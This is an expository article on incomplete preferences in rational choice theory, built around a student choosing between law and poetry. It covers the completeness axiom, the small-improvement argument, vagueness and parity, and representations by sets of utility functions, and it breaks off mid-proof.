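# Incomplete preferences: sets of utility functions and choice among maximal options

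## Preferences that leave some options unranked

An agent has incomplete preferences when, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. The standard theory of rational choice rules this out by assuming that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent. This assumption and a few others imply that a rational agent maximises a numerical quantity called utility. Since the early 1960s, economists, mathematicians and philosophers have worked out how much of this theory holds without the assumption, and they still disagree about whether a rational agent may have incomplete preferences.

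A student can become a lawyer (A) or a poet (B). A third option, A+, is the same legal career as A with slightly higher pay. She prefers A+ to A because they differ only in pay and she would rather have more money. She has no preference between A and B, but she does not regard them as equally good. Each is better in some respects, and after thinking it over she still has no rate at which she would trade one kind of advantage for the other. The extra pay does not settle the matter, so she leaves A+ and B unranked too.

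### Weak preference and the relations built from it

A single relation is enough to describe an agent's attitudes toward her options. She weakly prefers X to Y, written X ≿ Y, when she ranks X at least as high as Y. Decision theorists usually assume that this relation is reflexive (every option ranks at least as high as itself) and transitive (if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z). For any pair of options, X ≿ Y may or may not hold, and so may Y ≿ X, which gives four possible cases.

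| X ≿ Y? | Y ≿ X? | Relation | The student's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | strict preference for X, written X ≻ Y | A+ over A |
| no | yes | strict preference for Y, written Y ≻ X | the same pair, with A as X |
| yes | yes | indifference, written X ~ Y | A with an office on the third floor, or on the fourth |
| no | no | preference gap | A and B; A+ and B |

Completeness is the axiom that for any two options X and Y, either X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X, or both. An agent who is indifferent between many options can still satisfy it. Preferences violate it only if, for some pair of options, neither X ≿ Y nor Y ≿ X holds.

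Gaps in a person's preferences arise most naturally when options differ in several respects, and they can arise even when little is at stake. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, describes a consumer who wants more apples and more oranges but has no settled rate for exchanging one for the other. When she is offered four apples for two of her oranges, she can trade or keep what she has, and she weakly prefers neither option to the other.

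If an agent's preferences are complete and she does not strictly prefer B to A, then she ranks A at least as high as B. This inference can fail when preferences are incomplete, as with the student, who neither strictly prefers B to A nor ranks A at least as high as B. Many principles of choice have two versions, one phrased in terms of what an agent prefers and the other in terms of what she does not disprefer. The two versions are equivalent for an agent with complete preferences, but not for the student.

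### Lotteries and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The outcome of a career choice is uncertain, so the theory must also cover risky prospects. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, for instance a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of long unemployment. A certain outcome counts as the lottery that gives it probability 1. Lotteries can also be mixed. The mixture pX + (1 − p)Z yields lottery X with probability p and lottery Z otherwise.

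Suppose that a function u assigns a number to each outcome. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of those numbers, each weighted by the probability of its outcome:

EU(X) = Σ p(o) · u(o), summed over the outcomes o of X.

If u(A) = 0.6 and u(unemployment) = 0, the 70–30 lottery above has an expected utility of 0.42. An agent conforms to expected utility theory if, for some utility function u, she weakly prefers X to Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y).

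In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that this way of ranking lotteries follows from conditions on preferences. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, lists the modern versions of these conditions as completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity.

Independence is the condition that X ≿ Y if and only if pX + (1 − p)Z ≿ pY + (1 − p)Z, for every lottery Z and every p above 0 and below 1. Mixing two options with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, must not change their ranking. Gustafsson gives the example of a person who violates independence by preferring $1 million for sure to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The preference reverses even though the second pair is just the first pair with a one-in-three chance of getting nothing mixed into both options.

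The rationale for independence depends on a lottery delivering one of its outcomes, not a blend of them. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, point out that few people's preferences over mixtures of coffee, milk and sugar satisfy the same condition, because the ingredients affect one another's taste. Independence also implies that if two outcomes are unranked, so are lotteries that differ only in which of the two they offer. Since the student does not rank A against B, she must also leave unranked a coin flip between A and unemployment and a coin flip between B and unemployment.

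Continuity excludes infinitely large differences in value. If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some mixture of X and Z, with a high enough chance of X, must be strictly preferred to Y, and some other mixture, with a high enough chance of Z, must be strictly worse than Y. A person who likes two candy bars better than one, and one better than sudden death, but who would accept no chance of death whatever for the second bar, violates it. (The example is Gustafsson's.)

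The theorem is that an agent's preferences over lotteries with finitely many outcomes satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function u represents them by expected utility. The functions that represent the same preferences are exactly those obtained by multiplying u by a positive constant and adding any constant.

Such a function describes an agent's preferences compactly. A hundred outcomes form 4,950 pairs and infinitely many lotteries, but a hundred numbers determine the ranking of all those lotteries. The agent can choose from any finite menu by computing the expected utility of each option and taking the highest, so at least one option is always best. The numbers represent preferences the agent already has, rather than amounts of pleasure that explain those preferences. *Rationality in Economics* makes the same point about choice without risk, treating two utility functions as equivalent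 whenever they represent the same ordering. An ordering in this sense is complete, meaning that it ranks every pair of options.

A single utility function can represent only complete preferences, because of any two real numbers one is at least as large as the other. Whatever number the student assigned to B, it would be at least as large as u(A) or at most as large, so the function would represent her as ranking the two careers. It is more instructive to see where the three-step construction of u used in the complete case breaks down.

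1. Fix a best outcome G and a worst outcome W, and for each outcome o consider the gambles that give G with probability p and W otherwise. When p is near 0 the agent prefers o, and when p is near 1 she prefers the gamble. Independence guarantees that raising p always improves the gamble, so she switches only once.
2. By completeness, she must at each p prefer o, prefer the gamble or be indifferent. Continuity excludes a strict preference at the switching point, since a strict preference there would persist if p moved a little. At that point she is therefore indifferent, and the probability at which it falls becomes u(o).
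3. Independence lets her replace each outcome in any lottery with the gamble she finds equal to it. The lottery collapses into one gamble between G and W, and the chance of G in that gamble is the lottery's expected utility. Comparing two lotteries now means comparing two probabilities.

For the student, the second step fails for B because there is no single probability at which her preference switches. Suppose, with invented figures, that she is indifferent between A and a gamble with a 60% chance of G, and between A+ and one with a 62% chance. She prefers B to any gamble with a chance below 50%, and she prefers any gamble with a chance above 80% to B. From 50% to 80%, both ends included, she has no ranking. A and A+ both fall in this range, so she ranks neither against B. These preferences can satisfy transitivity, independence and continuity. They violate only completeness, but without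 it B no longer has a single utility number. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, gave conditions under which a set of utility functions can replace the single function.

### Doubts about the axiom

Von Neumann and Morgenstern were themselves unsure about the completeness axiom. In the 1953 edition of their book, they called it "very dubious" whether an idealisation that treats the axiom as valid is appropriate or even convenient, a remark quoted by McCarthy and colleagues. They also sketched an alternative in which a list of numbers, rather than a single number, would measure an agent's utility, but they did not develop it.

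The mathematician Robert Aumann gave the first systematic treatment of incomplete preferences. His *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) develops a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's that does not assume completeness. Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms (quoted in Lederman). He thought that all the axioms describe real people inaccurately, but he found only completeness hard to accept even as a norm. He asked whether rationality demands that a person make definite comparisons between all possible lotteries.

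Aumann poses a question and reports an intuition, but he gives little argument. The form of the axioms gives the intuition some support. Transitivity, independence and continuity are conditional. They require an agent who has certain preferences to have or lack certain others, and an agent who violates one of them holds attitudes that clash. Completeness instead requires an agent, for every pair of options, to prefer one or be indifferent, whatever her other attitudes are. It is not obvious what the student's missing preference between A and B clashes with. A defender of completeness therefore has to find a clash elsewhere, for example in the sequences of choices that a gap would permit.

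Dropping completeness can also separate versions of the other axioms that would otherwise be equivalent. Suppose an agent strictly prefers any mixture of X and Y to Z, provided the mixture gives X a positive probability. One form of continuity, which McCarthy and colleagues adopt, then requires her to weakly prefer Y to Z. Aumann thought this too strong and required only that she not strictly prefer Z to Y. The two forms are equivalent if her preferences are complete, because she then weakly prefers Y to Z whenever she does not strictly prefer Z to Y. If her preferences are incomplete, the weaker form allows Y and Z to be unranked. The difference matters in proofs. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom: A Correction*, Aumann (1964) reported that one of his theorems was false as stated. It holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preference order, or if either of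 two stronger assumptions replaces his original continuity assumption.

Later writers have mostly agreed with Aumann that rationality does not require complete preferences. McCarthy and colleagues describe the importance of allowing for incomplete preferences as "by now beyond dispute", and the commentary *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects* (2022) calls the completeness axiom "normatively dubious". "Beyond dispute" is too strong, because a year after McCarthy and colleagues' paper, Gustafsson published a book arguing in detail that rationality does require completeness.

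### Rankings in the mind and patterns of choice

Some of the disagreement comes from two senses of the word "preference". Lederman, pointing to work by the economist Michael Mandler, separates psychological preference, which is how the agent mentally ranks the options, from revealed preference, which is a pattern in what the agent chooses. It is natural to think that psychological preferences are incomplete, but not that revealed preferences are.

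On the second reading, completeness follows almost directly from the definition of preference. Suppose that "she weakly prefers X to Y" just means that she would take X, at least sometimes, if X and Y were the only options. If the student must choose between law and poetry, she will take one of them, and taking it counts as weakly preferring it, so her preferences can't leave the two unranked.

The difficulty then moves to transitivity. Suppose she would choose A over B, and B over A+. Neither choice goes against any ranking she has. Read as preferences, though, they give A ≿ B and B ≿ A+, so transitivity yields A ≿ A+, which contradicts her strict preference for the better-paid job. The same contradiction arises if she sometimes takes B and sometimes law, whichever salary is on offer, because she then appears indifferent between B and each of the law jobs, and hence between the law jobs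 themselves. If she happens to take law every time, an observer would record a complete and transitive ranking and miss that she leaves some options unranked.

The easy defence of completeness therefore makes the axiom only a convention for describing behaviour, which Aumann did not need to deny. It leaves open whether an agent who lacks a mental ranking of two lotteries is making a mistake.

A difficulty with the mental reading supports Aumann's doubt about completeness. Nobody has ever formed an attitude towards more than a tiny fraction of the possible lotteries, so if a preference were a ranking already present in the mind, no finite mind could have complete preferences. Gustafsson takes a position between the two readings. He suggests that a preference between X and Y is a disposition to have a certain psychologically real mental ranking of them if one were to compare them. He compares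 this to a calculator, which has a small procedure for producing sums when needed instead of storing the sum of every pair of numbers. In the same way, an agent could have complete preferences by having some procedure that would rank any two lotteries once she considered them.

This answers the objection that completeness requires infinitely many opinions. The answer does not apply to the student, who has compared A and B. On Gustafsson's account, she has a gap between them because comparing them would leave her, and has left her, without a ranking, whereas someone who has never thought about law or poetry may have a definite preference between them. Gustafsson still thinks the student's preferences are irrational, but his argument rests on the trades he believes a gap would lead her to accept.

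## How a preference gap differs from indifference, ignorance and vagueness

The student prefers neither law to poetry nor poetry to law. She may have a preference gap, but she may instead be indifferent, she may not know which career is better, or "better" may be too vague for the comparison to have an answer. The better-paid law job, A+, helps to tell these cases apart.

### The small-improvement argument

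Philosophers use A+ to exclude indifference, in what they call the small-improvement argument. It has four premises:

1. The student does not prefer A to B.
2. She does not prefer B to A.
3. She prefers A+ to A.
4. She does not prefer A+ to B.

She is not indifferent between A and B. If she were, B would rank level with A, and since she prefers A+ to A, she would also prefer A+ to B. That contradicts premise 4. Premises 1 and 2 rule out a strict preference in either direction, so she has a preference gap.

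The argument needs one transitivity assumption, PI-transitivity (P for strict preference, I for indifference): if X ≻ Y and Y ~ Z, then X ≻ Z. This follows from the transitivity of weak preference. If A+ ≻ A and A ~ B, then A+ ≿ A and A ≿ B, so A+ ≿ B. If B ≿ A+ also held, then A ≿ B would give A ≿ A+, which contradicts A+ ≻ A.

Much of the literature makes the argument about value instead of preference, with "better than" in place of "preferred to". Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, takes an example from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was a better artist than the other. If Mozart had lived a little longer and composed another Requiem and a couple of operas, he would have been a better artist than he actually was, but that would not have made him better than Michelangelo. So Mozart and Michelangelo were not equally good.

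The argument also works with changes other than a small improvement. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024) distinguish three versions, each of which keeps premises 1 and 2 and adds a variant of A.

| Variant of A | Added premises | Condition that excludes A ~ B |
|---|---|---|
| slightly better (A+) | A+ ≻ A, but not A+ ≻ B | PI: X ≻ Y and Y ~ Z imply X ≻ Z |
| slightly worse (A−) | A ≻ A−, but not B ≻ A− | IP: X ~ Y and Y ≻ Z imply X ≻ Z |
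| neither better nor worse (A′) | A′ ~ A, and either A′ ≻ B or B ≻ A′ | II: X ~ Y and Y ~ Z imply X ~ Z |

They prove that each version establishes a gap between A and B if and only if the agent's ranking of the three options satisfies the condition in the last column. Full transitivity implies all three conditions. In their example of a neutral variant, a music lover is indifferent between two Bob Dylan concerts in Amsterdam in 2009. She prefers the second to a 1966 Bayreuth performance of *Tristan und Isolde*, because of one song that Dylan sang only that night, but she has no strict preference between the first concert and the opera. If her indifference is transitive, she has a gap between those two. This condition, II-transitivity, is the easiest to doubt, because differences too slight to notice one at a time can add up to a noticeable one.

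Suzumura consistency, a weaker condition that the economist Kotaro Suzumura introduced in 1976, is enough to show that there is a gap somewhere among the three options, but not where. It requires that if a chain of weak preferences leads from X to Y (X ≿ … ≿ Y), the agent does not strictly prefer Y to X. Van Hees and colleagues prove that, in all three versions, the ranking of the three options is incomplete if and only if it is Suzumura consistent. Suppose the student is Suzumura consistent but indifferent between A and B. She cannot weakly prefer B to A+, because A ≿ B ≿ A+ would be a chain from A to A+, which she strictly prefers to A. By premise 4 she does not strictly prefer A+ to B either, so the gap lies between A+ and B.

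Without some such condition, the premises do not rule out complete preferences. The student could prefer A+ to A and be indifferent between B and each of the law jobs. This ranking is complete, satisfies all four premises and contains no cycle of strict preferences. A+ and B are both best options, since she weakly prefers each to everything on the menu. Van Hees and colleagues conclude that the small-improvement argument does not by itself establish incompleteness. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* goes further by constructing a reverse argument that starts from completeness. Someone who accepts the four premises must give up completeness or transitivity, and needs an independent reason for choosing which to give up.

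However, if the student's complete ranking makes her indifferent between poetry and each of two law jobs, one of which she prefers to the other, her indifference no longer means that the options are interchangeable. It behaves just as a gap would, so the defender of completeness has kept the axiom largely by renaming the relation. Van Hees and colleagues add that this ranking may expose her to exploitation. It violates Suzumura consistency, which rules out cycles containing a strict preference, whereas an incomplete ranking can satisfy that condition. They conclude that small changes may reveal a problem for rational choice only if the ranking is complete. That conclusion depends on Suzumura consistency being enough for rationality, which Gustafsson disputes with his money-pump argument for completeness.

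### Insensitivity to souring

An agent with a preference gap between two options, like an agent who is indifferent between them, has no strict preference to act on. In a thought experiment, *Money-Pump Arguments* starts with preferences that conform to expected utility theory and replaces every indifference with a gap. The new preferences violate completeness, but they are equivalent to the old ones in practice and no more exploitable. If nothing else distinguished a gap from indifference, completeness would have no practical content.

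Gustafsson distinguishes a preference gap from indifference by how each responds to small changes. A gap between X and Y is insensitive to some sourings, meaning that at least one of them has a slightly worse version that the agent still does not rank against the other. In the student's invented figures, a law job with slightly lower pay is equivalent to a 58% chance of the best outcome, which makes it worse than A but still within the range that she does not rank against B. If she were indifferent between A and B, the pay cut would make her prefer B.

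Joseph Raz had used the same test for value in the 1980s. If neither of two options is better than the other, and one can be improved without becoming better than the other, then they are not equally good either, and are incommensurable. He called this "the mark of incommensurability". As Rabinowicz notes, Raz allowed that two options could be incommensurable without this mark, so that anything better than one was also better than the other. Gustafsson treats a gap of that kind as indifference. He includes insensitivity to some souring in his definition of a gap, without arguing that every gap must have it.

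He also argues that if a gap survives a souring (a slight worsening) of one option, it should survive a souring of the other. A gap involves some perplexity about how two options compare, and if that perplexity is large enough to remain after a small loss on one side, it should remain after a small loss on the other. A possible counterexample is a gap between existing and never existing, since never existing seems to have no slightly worse version. Gustafsson excludes such cases by restricting the theory to outcomes that could occur in some decision the agent might face.

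John Broome has suggested a different way to separate equality from incomparability. Two things are equally good if neither is better than the other, anything better than one is better than the other, and anything worse than one is worse than the other. On this definition, no transitivity premise is needed to show from A+ that A and B are not equally good. But the definition also makes equal goodness transitive by stipulation. Gustafsson wants to argue that rational preferences are transitive, so he avoids a preference version of the definition.

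### Not knowing which option is better

The student may lack a preference because she does not know which career is better. Rabinowicz, following Chang, raises this as an objection to the value version of the argument. Options like Mozart and Michelangelo are so different that they are hard to compare, and perhaps we can rationally conclude only that we are uncertain. One of them may be the better artist, or they may be exactly equal. If they are equal, the improved Mozart is better than Michelangelo and we have failed to notice.

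This objection has less force against gaps in preference. Suppose the student thinks law is equally likely to be 10 units better or 10 units worse than poetry. If she cares about expected value, she is indifferent between A and B, and extra pay worth one unit would make her prefer A+ to B. An agent can therefore be quite ignorant of what is good for her and still have complete preferences that are sensitive to small improvements. Her preferences could be insensitive to them if she had no definite probabilities for the two possibilities, but that would only move the gap into her beliefs.

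Ignorance also calls for a different response than a preference gap does. A student who does not know which career is better has reason to talk to lawyers and poets before she chooses. If she has a gap, she may know everything relevant about both careers and still not rank them, in which case more information would not help.

### Vague comparisons

A man with thinning hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. On a common account, a sentence about him is indeterminate if it is true on some acceptable ways of making "bald" precise and false on others. The student's comparison may be similar, since making "better career" precise would require an exact rate of exchange between money and the rewards of writing. Each acceptable rate yields a complete ranking, but some rank both law jobs above poetry and others rank poetry above both. "A+ is better than B" is then neither true nor false,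 so the fourth premise of the value version, that A+ is not better than B, is not true, and the argument is unsound. Rabinowicz points out that it could be determinately true that the options are commensurable but indeterminate how they compare.

Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, calls this soft incommensurateness. In the hard kind, which Raz had in mind, it is false that either option is better and false that they are equally good. The two kinds could in principle occur together, with a hard region in the middle and vague borders around it. This is a natural way to describe the student's gap, since nobody's comparisons have edges as sharp as the exact 80% limit in the invented figures.

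Broome argued in 1997 that hard incommensurateness with vague borders is incoherent. His argument rests on what he calls the collapsing principle: if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then it is true that x is better than y. Constantinescu's *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy* (2011) sets out the reasoning, which applies to the student's gambles as follows.

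1. Suppose that gambles with a high chance of the best outcome are better than B, and that those in some middle range are hard-incommensurate with B. Between the two groups lie borderline gambles, for which it is neither true nor false that they are better than B.
2. Take a borderline gamble g. It is false that B is better than g, because this is false of the gambles in the middle range and g is better than they are.
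3. It is not false that g is better than B, because that claim is indeterminate.
4. By the collapsing principle, g is better than B. But then g is not a borderline case, which contradicts the first step.

So either the edges of the middle range are sharp or there is no middle range. Broome thinks sharp edges are implausible and concludes that all incommensurateness is vagueness.

To support the collapsing principle, Broome imagines a committee that names each new suburb of Canberra after the greatest Australian who does not yet have one. If it is false that Wye was greater than Exe, but not false that Exe was greater than Wye, the committee should clearly choose Exe, and Broome thinks this could not be so clear unless Exe was greater. Chang replies that the principle shows only that the two judgments cannot both stand. We could give up either one, and giving up the second means accepting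 that it is false that Exe was greater. Constantinescu answers with a version of the principle stated in degrees of truth, on which x is better than y whenever "x is better than y" is truer than "y is better than x".

Erik Carlson's counterexample is harder to answer. Alf and Beth are equal in every quality that clearly makes for a good philosopher, but Alf has more rhetorical skill, and it is indeterminate whether rhetorical skill counts. So it is indeterminate whether Alf is the better philosopher, but false that Beth is, since rhetorical skill certainly does not count against anyone. The collapsing principle then implies that Alf is determinately better. Constantinescu replies that the vagueness is in "good philosopher", not in the comparison, and restricts the principle to terms whose criteria are settled. This protects the principle, but the cases the argument is about also involve terms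 with disputed criteria. People disagree about what makes a career good as well as about how to weigh its parts.

Herlitz and Andersson (2018) propose a weaker collapsing principle meant to avoid counterexamples of this type. *Propping Up the Collapsing Principle* (2015) defends the original principle but concludes that the debate will reach a stalemate unless someone finds a better argument for it. Others defend the vagueness view without the principle. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson argues that vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features of incommensurability. Broome's later chapter, *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, gives two general arguments that he describes as inconclusive. For betterness in particular, he also argues that vagueness best explains a well-known problem about how to choose between incommensurate options.

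Constantinescu also has a more direct reason to suspect vagueness. Thomas Talentless, a novelist clearly worse than David Lodge, could become Manfred Masterson, who is clearly better than Lodge, through tiny additions of insight to his work. No single addition seems enough to make the difference, which is typical of vague terms. This is good evidence that the comparison is vague at its edges, but weaker evidence about the middle, where one could still hold that neither he nor Lodge is better. Only the collapsing argument would rule that out.

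Chang objects that hard comparisons do not feel like borderline cases. She thinks it would be fine to flip a coin to decide whether a borderline man goes on the "bald" list, but not to decide whether keeping a promise is morally better than making people very happy. Constantinescu attributes the difference to the stakes. Whether Jaffa Cakes are cakes or biscuits is a trivial and arguably indeterminate question, but in 1991 the British tax authority went to court over it because chocolate-covered biscuits are taxed and cakes are not. People then argued seriously about the classification, though it was no less vague than before. If he is right, we can learn little about whether a comparison is vague from how arbitrary the choice feels.

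### Parity and incommensurability

Philosophers disagree about whether any relation holds between A and B when neither is better and they are not equally good. Raz says that none does. Chang thinks this conclusion wrongly assumes that better, worse and equal are the only ways two things can compare. She adds a fourth, parity, which holds between things that are good in very different ways but are still comparable. Derek Parfit and James Griffin had already suggested a similar relation, rough equality, which is like equality but is not transitive.

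In terms of weak preference, parity and incommensurability look the same. If the student regards law and poetry as on a par, she ranks neither at least as high as the other, so her preferences violate completeness as this theory defines it. Parity and incommensurability differ in what can justify her choice. If the careers are incommensurable, she cannot decide which to take by comparing them, and some philosophers worry that she could not rationally justify either choice. If they are on a par, the comparison does have a result, though it favours neither career. Constantinescu suspects that this gains little. Tossing a coin between two options on a par seems acceptable, so Chang's point about coin tosses would count against parity as much as against vagueness.

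On the vagueness reading, one career is best or the two are tied at each exact rate of exchange, but it is indeterminate which rate is right. Neither choice of career is then determinately a mistake, but taking the worse-paid law job when the better-paid one is available is a mistake at every rate.

Gustafsson thinks that an agent who is indifferent between two options is rationally permitted to choose either, whereas for an agent with a preference gap neither choice is rationally permitted, though neither is irrational. He grants that this difference does not matter for his argument that completeness is required, because neither choice is irrational in either case. Most other writers would say that an agent with a gap may choose either option.

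### Incomplete or indeterminate preferences

Preferences themselves may also be indeterminate. Perhaps a student choosing between law and the clarinet has a complete ranking, but it is indeterminate which one. Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, argues that it matters whether we call her preferences incomplete or indeterminate, because the money-pump argument for transitivity works only if they are indeterminate.

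The money-pump argument for transitivity might need completeness. Suppose that an agent has intransitive preferences, with X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z but not X ≿ Z. If her preferences are complete, she strictly prefers Z to X, and an exploiter can use that preference to get her to pay for a trade. If gaps are allowed, X and Z may be unranked, which leaves the exploiter no strict preference between them to use. Indeterminacy does not protect her in this way. Her preferences are complete on every way of making them precise, so she strictly prefers Z to X on each one where X ≿ Z fails.

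This creates a difficulty for anyone who uses the small-improvement argument to show that rational preferences can have gaps. The argument assumes PI-transitivity, but the standard defence of transitivity fails if such gaps exist. Defenders of gaps therefore need another reason to accept transitivity. Rabinowicz calls the transitivity of betterness a conceptual truth. This is harder to say of preferences, since people sometimes have intransitive ones.

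## Representing incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions

Transitivity needs no separate defence if the student forms her preferences by comparing careers in several respects. Suppose she scores each career for income and for the rewards of writing, and weakly prefers one career to another exactly when it scores at least as high on both. Her preferences are then transitive, because "at least as high" is transitive for numbers, but they can still be incomplete.

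A multi-utility representation of a preference relation is a set of functions such that X ≿ Y if and only if u(X) ≥ u(Y) for every function u in the set. The lists of numbers that von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed but did not develop would have been representations of this kind. The student's scores might be as follows.

| Option | u₁ (income) | u₂ (writing) |
|---|---|---|
| A (law) | 6 | 2 |
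| A+ (law, better paid) | 7 | 2 |
| B (poetry) | 2 | 6 |

A+ scores at least as high as A on both functions and higher on u₁, so she strictly prefers A+ to A. A scores higher than B on u₁ but lower on u₂, so she has a gap between them. The pay rise doesn't close the gap, because A+ still scores only 2 on u₂, which is below B's score. The gap would also remain after a large pay cut, as long as the law job's income score stayed above 2. She is indifferent between two options only if they have equal scores on both functions.

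X is weakly preferred to Y only if every function ranks X at least as high as Y, so adding a function to the set can remove weak preferences but never create them. If the student stopped caring about writing, only u₁ would remain, and she would rank all careers by income.

Each function can represent one respect in which options differ. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, gives the example of a buyer who compares cars by price, fuel efficiency, safety and style. Each function can also belong to a different member of a population, as when a government ranks policies by whether everyone finds one at least as good as the other. Or it can describe a taste that one person thinks she may have in the future.

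### Any reflexive and transitive ranking has a representation

The student's preferences came from scores, but the same kind of representation exists for preferences that did not. For each option Z, let u_Z(X) = 1 if X ≿ Z, and u_Z(X) = 0 otherwise. These functions represent any reflexive and transitive relation:

1. Suppose X ≿ Y. For any Z with u_Z(Y) = 1, we have Y ≿ Z, so X ≿ Z by transitivity and u_Z(X) = 1. For any Z with u_Z(Y) = 0, u_Z(X) cannot be lower. So u_Z(X) ≥ u_Z(Y) for every Z.
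2. Suppose u_Z(X) ≥ u_Z(Y) for every Z, and take Z = Y. Since Y ≿ Y by reflexivity, u_Y(Y) = 1. So u_Y(X) = 1, which means that X ≿ Y.

For the student, the functions u_A, u_A+ and u_B give A the scores (1, 0, 0), A+ the scores (1, 1, 0) and B the scores (0, 0, 1). These three functions yield the same preferences as the two in the table above.

*Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations of preorders* (Alcantud, Bosi and Zuanon, 2015) credits the general result to *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations* (Evren and Ok, 2011). The result also holds for complete preferences, including some that no single function can represent. Consider a person who ranks combinations of health and money by health alone, and uses money only to break ties. To represent her preferences with one function, each level of health would need its own interval of numbers, and these intervals could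 not overlap. There are uncountably many levels of health, but only countably many non-overlapping intervals fit on the number line, because each contains a different fraction and there are only countably many fractions. The set of functions u_Z does represent her preferences.

The result covers every reflexive and transitive relation, so we learn little from it about any particular agent. The functions only record her preferences in another form, one option at a time. Representations become more informative when the functions must meet further conditions.

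### Continuous functions and finite sets

One such condition is continuity. The functions u_Z jump from 0 to 1, which is awkward for options that vary by degrees, such as jobs at slightly different salaries. If every function in the set is continuous, the preference relation must be closed. This means that if X₁ ≿ Y₁, X₂ ≿ Y₂ and so on, and the Xs approach X while the Ys approach Y, then X ≿ Y. The reason is that each function gives every X in the sequence at least as high a score as the matching Y, so by continuity it gives X at least as high a score as Y.

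Alcantud and colleagues report that Evren and Ok proved a converse for a class of spaces that includes bundles of finitely many goods. In those spaces, every closed relation has a representation by continuous functions. Evren and Ok call the requirements for such representations "surprisingly weak", except when the set of functions must be finite. Ok had earlier obtained continuous representations by a list of functions for preferences that are "not too incomplete", in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation* (2002).

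An example shows why it is harder to represent preferences with a finite set of functions. An employer considers n skills and weakly prefers one applicant to another exactly when the first has every skill that the second has. One function per skill, equal to 1 for applicants who have it and 0 for the rest, represents these preferences, and no smaller set does. Let Sᵢ be an applicant whose only skill is skill i, and let Tᵢ be an applicant with every skill except i. The employer does not weakly prefer Tᵢ to Sᵢ, so some function must score Sᵢ above Tᵢ. A single function cannot do this for two different skills i and j, because it would have to satisfy u(Sᵢ) > u(Tᵢ) ≥ u(Sⱼ) > u(Tⱼ) ≥ u(Sᵢ), which is impossible. By the same argument, infinitely many skills need infinitely many functions. Aryal (2025) notes in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* that the smallest number of functions corresponds to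 what order theorists call the dimension of the relation.

### Using one order-preserving function instead

Aumann had asked when an agent with incomplete preferences has a single utility function that gives X a higher score than Y whenever X ≻ Y, and the same score whenever X ~ Y. Economists call such a function order-preserving, or a Richter–Peleg utility function.

The function f = u₁ + u₂ is order-preserving for the student's three careers. It scores A at 8, A+ at 9 and B at 8. The function 2u₁ + u₂ is also order-preserving and puts B below both law jobs, while u₁ + 2u₂ puts B above both. Each function keeps all her strict preferences and indifferences but adds rankings that she does not have, so someone who knew only one of them could not tell that there is a gap in her preferences, or where it lies.

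However, if the student maximises the order-preserving function f, she never chooses an option when a strictly preferred one is available, because the preferred one would score higher. Maximising a single function from a representing set may not guarantee this. For example, u₂ gives A and A+ the same score, so she could choose A when A+ is available by maximising u₂ alone. Alcantud and colleagues prove that the two approaches can be combined whenever an order-preserving function f exists. The method is to replace each function v in any multi-utility representation with all the functions v + αf, where α is a positive fraction. Each new function is order-preserving, and together they still represent the preferences, because the effect of f vanishes as α approaches 0.

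The multiples of f must include arbitrarily small ones. With α = 4, u₂ + 4f gives A+ and B the same score of 38 and u₁ + 4f puts A+ ahead, so the student would appear to prefer A+ to B. With α = 0.1, u₂ + 0.1f still puts B ahead, so the gap remains.

Some preferences have no order-preserving function. For example, the person who ranks by health first has complete preferences, so an order-preserving function would represent them fully, but no single function can represent them. If countably many functions v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on represent an agent's preferences, however, an order-preserving function always exists. We can build one by rescaling the functions to share a common bound and adding them up with weights ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on.

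### Sets of expected utility functions

For lotteries, it is natural to require each function in the set to be an expected utility. An expected multi-utility representation is a set U of functions on outcomes such that X ≿ Y if and only if the expected utility of X is at least that of Y for every u in U.

The sizes of the scores now matter as well as their order. Suppose the student can have A for certain, or a lottery that gives A+ with probability p and B otherwise. On u₂, the lottery scores at least as high as A for every p. On u₁, it does so only if 7p + 2(1 − p) ≥ 6, so p must be at least 0.8. She therefore prefers the lottery if the chance of ending up as a poet is 20% or less, and otherwise she has a gap between the lottery and A. If u₁ gave A+ a score of 10 instead of 7, her ranking of the three careers would not change, but she would accept up to a 50% chance of ending up as a poet.

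In a 2004 paper, Dubra and colleagues proved that such a representation exists under conditions close to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. They assume that the outcomes form a compact metric space, such as salaries from zero to some maximum. Under this assumption, a preference relation over lotteries has an expected multi-utility representation by continuous functions if and only if it is reflexive, transitive and closed and satisfies independence.

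The proof is easiest to follow with finitely many outcomes. A lottery is then a list of probabilities, one for each outcome, and X − Y is the list of changes in those probabilities when an agent exchanges Y for X.

1. Let C be the set of all differences X − Y with X ≿ Y, together with their non-negative multiples. These are the shifts that the agent accepts.
2. Independence implies that only the direction of a shift matters. Suppose X − Y = λ(X′ − Y′) for some λ > 0. Then X + λY′ = Y + λX′, so mixing X with Y′ in the proportions 1 to λ gives the same lottery as mixing Y with X′ in those proportions. Call this lottery M, and let N be the mixture of Y and Y′ in the same proportions. By independence, X ≿ Y if and only if M ≿ N, and X′ ≿ Y′ if and only if M ≿ N. So the agent accepts both exchanges or neither, and X ≿ Y exactly when X − Y belongs to C.
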